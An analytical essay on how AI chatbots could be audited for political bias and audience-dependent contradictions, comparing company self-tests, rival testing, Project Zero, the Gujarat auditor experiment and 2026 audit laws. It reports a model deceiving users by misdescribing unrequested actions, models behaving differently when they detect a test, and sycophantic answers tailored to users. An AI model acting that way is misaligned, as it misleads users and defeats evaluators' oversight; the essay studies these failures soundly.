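| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Its own | 94% |
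| GPT-5 | OpenAI | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic wrote the test and supplied the main grader, yet its models came third and fourth, which counts in its favour. But its announcement called Sonnet 4.5 "more even-handed than GPT-5", which scored five points lower, and similar to Gemini, which scored three points higher.

A rough statistical check gives little reason to call one of these two gaps a difference and the other a tie. If each pair is an independent pass or fail, Gemini's lead over Sonnet is about 3.8 standard errors and Sonnet's lead over GPT-5 is about 4.7, so neither looks like luck. But a model that fails on one abortion prompt will probably fail on the next. If only the 150 topics count as independent, the gaps shrink to about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, and either could be luck.

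The models' system prompts also weren't equal. Claude's included recently added instructions on political even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledged that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, though Gemini came first without them.

Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample as a check. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The check makes simple favouritism less likely, but both graders could still miss the same problems.

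The bigger problem is that the test can reward audience-dependent contradictions. A chatbot could tell an organiser that a higher minimum wage is an excellent idea and tell an owner that it is a terrible one, and it would score highly for even-handedness if it argued both with equal care. So would Marsh, if she made her ethanol promises to the growers and the donors with equal warmth. The test also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which comes closer to catching such contradictions. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on that measure with 46%.

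Anthropic had commercial reasons to publish its bias results. Fortune (2025) connected the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which made a reputation for neutrality more valuable. OpenAI's own result, published a month earlier, couldn't embarrass a competitor because it compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

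Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for other companies' models. Competitors can still run the test themselves because Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions, which is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a campaign tracker posting raw footage.

### Using several companies' models as graders

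In October 2025, Anthropic also introduced Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and another grades the conversation, and used it to test 14 models in 111 scenarios (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). Anthropic's published sycophancy scores, where lower is better, ranged from about 0.007 to about 0.04. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best score. The two worst were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and an older Claude model, Opus 3.

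Readers of the earlier version had to trust that Anthropic's test hadn't favoured Anthropic's latest product. *Petri 2.0* (2026), which Anthropic released in January, made this easier to believe. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI played the users, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each graded every transcript. With 181 scenarios, two simulated users and three graders, each model got 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it.

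Using graders from different companies reduces the risk that a model will favour others made by its own company. But Anthropic still chose the scenarios and the qualities to grade, and such choices can make a company's own models score best.

Some models also detect that they are being tested, much as a candidate notices a tracker. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which cut the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47%. Even so, recent Claude models commented on being tested much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. Opus 4.5's good results may therefore be partly due to it behaving better when it detects a test.

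This gives rivals a reason to test with ordinary questions. A chatbot is more likely to treat a prompt as a possible test when it puts the chatbot in charge of a city's water supply than when a user who mentions owning a restaurant asks about the minimum wage. But the company might find 400 nearly identical questions from one account suspicious, even if the model doesn't treat them as a test.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. This is a fairly clear admission that people might not trust a test made by a competitor, even one they can run themselves.

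### What a company gains by exposing a rival

Several companies sell chatbots, so whoever pays to expose a rival shares the benefit with the others, as in a crowded primary.

Suppose one of six companies proves that a competitor's model gives users whatever answers they want to hear, and the competitor loses 100,000 customers. Of these, 30,000 give up on chatbots and 70,000 spread evenly across the other five companies, so the tester gains 14,000. But people who read the story may wonder whether their own chatbot does the same. If 20,000 of the tester's customers leave for that reason, the tester ends up with 6,000 fewer customers and also has to pay for the test.

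Mutual silence is more attractive to AI companies than to candidates, because customers who lose faith in chatbots can stop paying for them, whereas one candidate still wins the seat if voters lose faith in both. Sycophancy is one fault the companies might prefer not to mention. Bowman and colleagues found it in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company could answer an attack with transcripts of the other's model being sycophantic.

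It is also unclear how much customers would care. Marsh's growers would be furious about what she told the donors because they stand to lose a subsidy. A restaurant owner who learns that the chatbot gave an organiser the opposite opinion has lost nothing obvious, and may still prefer the answer she got. Some customers will object to flattery instead of advice, but advertising a less agreeable chatbot is a risk for a company.

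AI companies have a stronger incentive to test each other's models in two cases. The first is when a company is new and has few customers. It has little to lose from general distrust, so it might gain its 14,000 customers and lose almost none. The second is when a government or large employer is choosing one chatbot for thousands of people, because it has more reason than a single user to worry about contradictory answers. A company competing for that contract could profit from showing that its rival's model is unreliable, particularly if the buyer asks for evidence.

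So far, the leading AI companies have mostly published comparisons in which their own models do well or at least respectably. These comparisons are useful, but they resemble a candidate's advertisement about her own record more than a research book on her opponent.

### Getting permission to test

Marsh can keep her opponent's tracker out of a donors' dinner but can't easily keep him away from the county fair, whereas an AI company can block a competitor from every conversation with its model.

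Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its Claude models on 1 August 2025, after the two companies had finished testing each other's models but before they published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products.

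OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related subjects such as self-harm and defamation. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI defended this as industry-standard benchmarking that helped it improve safety. OpenAI called Anthropic's decision to cut off its access disappointing and pointed out that it hadn't cut off Anthropic in return.

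Anthropic said it would still give access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". It didn't say whether OpenAI would qualify. A test of political consistency seems to fall within the exception, but Anthropic decides who gets access, even though the results might embarrass it.

Anthropic's worry was reasonable, because the same answers can serve both purposes. If OpenAI asks Claude 10,000 questions about self-harm, it learns both where Claude is unsafe and how a competitor handles a difficult subject. The exception is hard to enforce without knowing what the tester will do with the answers. Anthropic had already cut most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude that June, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. The Decoder quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

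A company could test a rival's model by opening ordinary accounts under invented names, as some trackers did to get into online campaign events in 2020. It would have to disclose this in the published report for others to check its work, and the rival could then close the accounts and accuse it of breaking the rules. Paying an outside firm to run the test, as campaigns do for research, would be less awkward, but the firm's report would deserve as much suspicion as one from the company itself.

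### Google's Project Zero

Google already publishes flaws in its competitors' products. Since 2014 it has paid a team of security researchers, Project Zero, to look for flaws in widely used software, including Microsoft's and Apple's. The team reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and normally gives it 90 days to release a fix, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details. If the company releases a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that people can install it.

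Project Zero applies these rules to Google's products too, and has kept to them when a competitor objected. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, and Microsoft complained publicly that Google should have waited.

Google has a reason to pay for this beyond embarrassing Microsoft, because many of its customers use its services on Windows computers and iPhones, and flaws in those products put them at risk. An AI company has less to gain from fixing a competitor's chatbot, unless distrust of one chatbot spreads to the rest.

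A fixed deadline would also make it harder for a company to save a finding for the week of a product launch, since it would have to report a contradiction to its rival as soon as it confirmed one and publish on a set date. But ninety days might be too long near an election, because a company that reported a problem on 1 September would publish on 30 November, after Americans had voted. The seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting might suit political answers better.

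AI companies would find it harder to copy the way Project Zero proves its claims. A security researcher can send Microsoft a short program that makes Windows do something it should never do, such as give an ordinary user control of the whole computer. Microsoft's engineers can run the program to check the claim. Some flaws appear only now and then, but one successful attack is usually enough proof, because even a 1% chance of an ordinary user gaining that control is unacceptable.

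One answer from a chatbot proves almost nothing. A rival would need to send the organiser's and the owner's exact wording, the model version and all 400 answers. The model's developer would then have to rerun the test, and might get 59% and 51% instead of 62% and 48%, a gap of only 1.6 standard errors. The first result may have been luck, the real gap may be smaller, or an update may have partly fixed the problem.

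The two companies might also disagree about whether the model has a fault. Its maker could say that organisers and owners should get different answers because they have different concerns. If the maker did change the model, the tester would need new questions to check the repair, since the maker might have corrected only the answers about the minimum wage. A company could still follow Project Zero's procedure, but it would need to decide in advance how large a gap counts as a fault and which questions should get the same answer.

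### Political groups as testers

Campaigns and parties have fewer conflicts of interest than AI companies do when testing chatbots. They don't sell chatbots, so they lose nothing if the public trusts chatbots less, and a company that bans developing competing products has no obvious reason to exclude them under that rule. They also care about answers to political questions, which are a small part of an AI company's business.

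Run for Something, a progressive group that supports candidates for office, has built a tool called Campsight to monitor chatbots' answers about candidates. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, told WTOP that the project began when the group tried to find out how ChatGPT was describing its 400 or so endorsed candidates. The answers varied widely. Some chatbots left out legitimate candidates in large statewide races, and many would, surprisingly, rank candidates or recommend one.

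Haines also found that chatbots gave different answers, drawn from different sources, when asked the same question in another language, even after his team translated the answers back. This is closer to an audience-dependent contradiction than anything in the companies' published tests, because two voters in the same district could get different accounts of the same race. The difference need not involve flattery, since chatbots often search the web before answering and a search in Spanish may find other pages. Haines was still looking for the cause. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was the ordinary variation he had noticed in English.

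The tool's main purpose is to help campaigns. Voters have started asking candidates who come to their doors about things ChatGPT has said, and campaigns want to know about those answers beforehand. When a chatbot omits a candidate or describes her inaccurately, the campaign can add detailed policy pages and answers to common questions to its website, where the chatbot may find them. Run for Something is therefore checking the answers while helping its customers influence them, and it has little reason to complain if a chatbot's answers become too favorable to a progressive candidate.

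A conservative group with a similar tool would have the opposite bias, and the two groups together might find most of the faults, as the theory of opposed advocates predicts. If a chatbot praised Marsh to users who seemed to like her and criticised her to users who didn't, her supporters would publicise the criticism and her opponent's supporters would publicise the praise, each accusing the chatbot of favouring the other side. Provided both groups had published their questions and enough of the answers, anyone who compared the complaints could see that the chatbot was favouring whoever was asking.

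## Independent auditors of AI outputs

An auditor who sells no chatbot and supports no candidate has a large advantage over a rival because an AI company might give them access to private data. Anthropic would be foolish to show OpenAI its users' conversations, but it could show them to an outsider who had promised confidentiality. The auditor could then compare what the chatbot told real restaurant owners with what it told real union organisers, instead of relying on invented users. They could also read the company's standing instructions to the model. The company would have to remove names from the conversations first, and some users would still object.

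An independent auditor can also announce the sample size and pass mark before testing, because it has no stake in the result. It should keep the questions secret until testing is over, or companies will train their models on them.

The third advantage is a duty to report passes as well as failures. Suppose one chatbot in five tells different users incompatible things, and a test catches 80% of the faulty ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If an independent auditor reports a pass, the chance that the chatbot is faulty falls from 20% to

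0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%.

A rival that finds no problem with a chatbot publishes nothing, so readers can't tell whether it looked. If they think there is a 50% chance that it did, its silence lowers their estimated probability of a problem only to about 13%. A customer choosing between chatbots therefore learns much more from a published passing result than from the absence of a scandal.

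All this assumes that the auditor searches thoroughly and reports honestly. Dewatripont and Tirole argued that a lone investigator may search too little, and an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may not want to report what they find. Unusually good evidence on the second problem comes from Indian factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required a yearly environmental audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

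On paper, the system had serious safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a client after auditing it for three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Hardly anybody believed the reports. Auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

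In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these "backchecks" would happen but not where.

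In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000. An auditor gained nothing by exaggerating pollution, because a reading that was too high would not match the backchecks either.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules to check the auditors' ordinary reports. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

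Across all pollutants, the auditors had reported about 85 readings in 100 as within the limit, while the colleges found about 56, so about 29 in 100 were falsely reported as within the limit. Under the new rules, that figure fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 in 100. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still putting 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

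In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them, so the new rules didn't work by attracting more honest people.

Plants also responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

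The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear penalties. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold received a closure notice or lost their electricity over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over a limit.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

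### Why qualifications weren't enough

A hypothetical example shows why the old safeguards failed. Suppose an AI audit firm makes $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for four more years. If the firm reports a failure, there is a 50% chance that the client will replace it, so reporting the failure costs the firm $200,000 on average. If it reports a false pass, there is a 2% chance that a regulator will find out and bar it from auditing, which would cost it $2 million in other business, or $40,000 on average. A firm that cares only about money will therefore report the false pass.

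Suppose a second laboratory repeats 20% of the firm's tests and catches every false pass among them. Lying then costs the firm $400,000 on average, twice as much as honesty. If someone other than the client also chooses the auditor each year, an honest report no longer costs the firm anything.

AI answers are in some ways easier to backcheck than smoke, because a second laboratory can put the same questions to the same version of a model. The Gujarat case also suggests that backcheckers should start where many results fall just below the limit. If a regulator counted a gap of 10 percentage points between two kinds of user as a fault, for example, and auditors then reported a great many gaps of 8 or 9, backcheckers should repeat those tests first.

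Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A chatbot that behaves better when it detects a test creates the same problem. The remedy in both cases is unannounced testing that looks like ordinary use.

### Who chooses the auditor in 2026

American lawmakers and AI companies made several new arrangements for outside checks in 2026. None of them copies the Gujarat reform.

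| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, seldom |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | No backchecks in published summaries |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The state, through rules and a registry |
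| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Nobody named |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled by the pledges | Not settled by the pledges | Not settled by the pledges |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government |

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable systems. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

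Wilson Sonsini, also a law firm, notes that developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. This presumably bars the auditor from owning the developer's shares but not from wanting to be hired again the next year, so the auditor may not be strictly independent.

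The public will see only a summary and a redacted report, which the developer must release within 30 days. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use and five years more, but DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to it. Without the full report, a state official would find it hard to tell whether an audit was thorough or the developer had paid for a favorable result.

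California chose a voluntary system. CIO Dive reported that on 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. The Government Operations Agency will oversee the SB 813 framework, according to a California State Senate press release. An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a commission to write its own audit standards, some of them stricter than the law, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

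A registry can keep out unqualified auditors and give people somewhere to complain. A March draft of AB 1405 also prohibited conflicts of interest, according to an automatic summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026). But Gujarat's auditors were also certified. A developer that can choose among registered auditors can choose a lenient one, and in a voluntary system it can skip the audit altogether.

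The White House accord of 29 September has even less force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page agreement, unenforceable in court, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

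Five weeks later, on 6 November, Desai (2026), the chief executive of an audit firm, made a similar complaint in Fortune. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai wrote that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, for example, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

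Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but she is right about the gap. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of audit quality. Gujarat had minimum qualifications for auditors, and they didn't prevent false reports. Independent review might do more if the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of only reading the file. Desai doesn't propose taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, although taking that choice away from the audited firms was central to the Gujarat experiment.

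She also mentions a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC, which combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular retesting suits chatbots because they change so often.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would match this. These evaluators could learn more than any visiting auditor, but they might also come to see things as their hosts do. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators might help, and so might having someone other than the company choose and pay them.

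Government institutes avoid the problem of fees. British taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so it has no client to lose. But it needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, and a government has its own interests, especially in what chatbots say about its policies. I would trust such an institute more to assess a model's hacking abilities than its answers about the minimum wage.

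### Safety, but not consistency

These arrangements are mostly about catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects that Illinois developers must address, including catastrophic-risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The list doesn't include whether a chatbot gives an organiser and a restaurant owner the same opinion. California's assessments concern compliance with state law, so they would cover consistency only if some law required it. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute's work would not focus on freedom of speech.

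The accord leaves slightly more room. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its promise to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Alignment roughly means whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and "areas like" leaves the list open. A company could therefore ask its auditor to look for sycophancy, though the quoted wording doesn't require it to.

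The auditors will also mostly check controls. They might confirm that a company has a sycophancy test, runs it before every release and shows the results to the board. This is worth knowing, but if the test is bad, the chatbot could still flatter everybody, and somebody has to question the chatbot to find that out.

### Giving a neutral auditor a reason to search

Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure, but an auditor looking for contradictions in an AI's outputs has to guess which of countless questions and kinds of user will produce one. A flat fee gives the auditor little reason to keep looking.

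A neutral body could pay outsiders for each problem they find, as software companies already do with "bug bounties" for security flaws, but it could end up paying for false alarms. Suppose it offers $2,000 for every confirmed inconsistency in a chatbot's political answers. A tester asks 100 questions and collects 400 answers to each, at one cent an answer, for a total of $400. Even if the chatbot treats everybody alike, about five questions will raise false alarms. If the body retests those at the usual 5% level, it will pay out $500 on average for chance results, leaving the tester with an average profit of $100.

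A stricter check solves this. If the body accepts only results that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests, the average payment for luck falls to $10. But a bounty still pays only for failures, so it turns an independent auditor into an adversarial one. Bounty hunters will also prefer 20 trivial contradictions to one important one that takes a month to find, unless the body pays more for important ones, which requires it to judge importance. If the company funds the bounty, it may exclude political topics from it.

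Gujarat's bonus was different because it rewarded auditors for accuracy, whatever the result. That is safer when auditors already know what to check, but it doesn't help them find what to check, since they can measure the wrong thing accurately.

Two teams assigned to argue opposite sides would search harder. One would try to show that a chatbot contradicts itself to please its users, and the other would try to show that it doesn't, or that the differences between its answers are reasonable. Each team would have a reason to expose the other's bad questions.

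Using two opposing teams costs about twice as much as using one, and they may be less opposed than they look. If both work for the same audit firm and want promotion there, neither will want to humiliate the other. Paying them by results restores the conflict, but each will then hide findings that help the other side, so the firm would need to log every test automatically. Somebody must also judge the outcome, and a judge who can't follow the statistics will choose the more persuasive team.

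A cheaper approach is to protect outside researchers who already want to look for flaws in AI systems. Many companies' terms of service restrict testing, and a researcher who breaks them may lose an account or receive a letter from a lawyer. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and co-authors (2025) proposed standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and broad company disclosure programmes with legal "safe harbours" for those who follow the rules. They also proposed a shared system for distributing the reports, because a flaw in one company's model may exist in others.

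Protection removes a risk for academics who already planned to test chatbots, but it gives nobody a reason to repeat their tests after the next update, when there is no new article to write. Companies would also have to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, since a rival could pay a friendly laboratory to collect answers for it.

### Letting rivals accuse and a neutral body check

Rivals are good at suspecting each other, but their accusations are not readily believed, so it makes sense to have them raise suspicions and have someone else check them. The following example shows how that could work for two invented companies, Alder and Birch.

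Suppose a company called Birch suspects that the chatbot of another company, Alder, supports a $15 minimum wage more often when the user is an organiser than when the user owns a restaurant. Birch sends a neutral body its exact questions, the model version and every answer it collected, with a deposit of $10,000. A panel that doesn't know which companies are involved decides whether both users should get the same answer. If the panel decides they should, the body collects 1,000 fresh answers for each user from ordinary-looking accounts and applies a pass mark that it published beforehand. Alder has a week to comment. The body then publishes all the answers and the verdict, and names Birch as the source of the claim whether or not the claim succeeded.

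Alder could avoid failing the retest by updating its chatbot first, so it would have to keep each version available to the body for, say, 90 days. If the old version fails and the new one passes, the body can report that the claim was right and that Alder has fixed the problem.

The deposit discourages speculative claims. Suppose a confirmed claim is worth $50,000 to Birch in new customers, and a failed one loses it the deposit. Birch gains on average by submitting any claim with more than a one in six chance of success. Raising the deposit to $50,000 would raise that threshold to one in two, but would shut out small companies and academics, so the body might ask them for a smaller deposit. Birch's record would also discourage speculative claims, because journalists would stop returning its calls if the body had confirmed only two of its 40 claims.

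Suppose rivals submit 60 claims in a year, of which 20 are real gaps of 14 points and 40 are flukes. If the rivals took every claim straight to the press, a reader who believed every story would be wrong two times in three. If the body instead collected 1,000 answers for each user and set a threshold that chance alone would reach once in 1,000 tests, it would confirm practically all of the real gaps and probably reject every fluke. At one cent each, the 120,000 answers would cost $1,200. Most of the body's budget would go to staff, especially people to debate which questions should get a single answer.

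The body could draw on the audit experiment in Gujarat. Every developer could pay into a central fund in proportion to its sales, so that no company could threaten to take its business elsewhere. The body could assign each retest to a laboratory at random and have a second laboratory repeat one in five retests.

This would remove several of the faults of political tracking. The body would publish every answer from the retest, so Birch couldn't clip Alder's answers the way the Republican Senate committee cut a candidate's remark to one second. Readers would learn about Birch's mistakes as well as its successes, whereas nobody outside American Bridge knows how many of its suspicions came to nothing. The method also doesn't require personnel files or cameras outside anybody's house. If the body used real users' conversations, though, privacy would become a problem again.

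Timing is harder to fix. The body could publish the date on Birch's evidence, so that people would notice if Birch had waited from March until a week before the election. But a chatbot, unlike a candidate, will repeat itself on request, so Birch could find the contradiction in March, collect the same evidence again in October and put the later date on it. The body could refuse to publish anything in the last fortnight before an election, though this would also keep true findings from voters.

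Faults that all the companies share would also go unreported. If Alder's and Birch's chatbots both flatter their users, neither company may want to submit the first claim. The body could set aside part of its budget to test the chatbots on questions that nobody has complained about, and allow claims from campaigns and researchers who have no chatbot to protect. Its own staff, on a flat salary, would then have to do some of the searching for faults.

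The scheme also would not stop developers from doing what Ellen Marsh did when she could no longer safely make opposite promises about ethanol. A developer can pass every test by teaching its chatbot to tell every user that people disagree about the minimum wage. That kind of answer is good for some questions. The body could publish how often each chatbot declines to take a position, but a user who wanted to know whether the policy would close her restaurant would still not get an answer.
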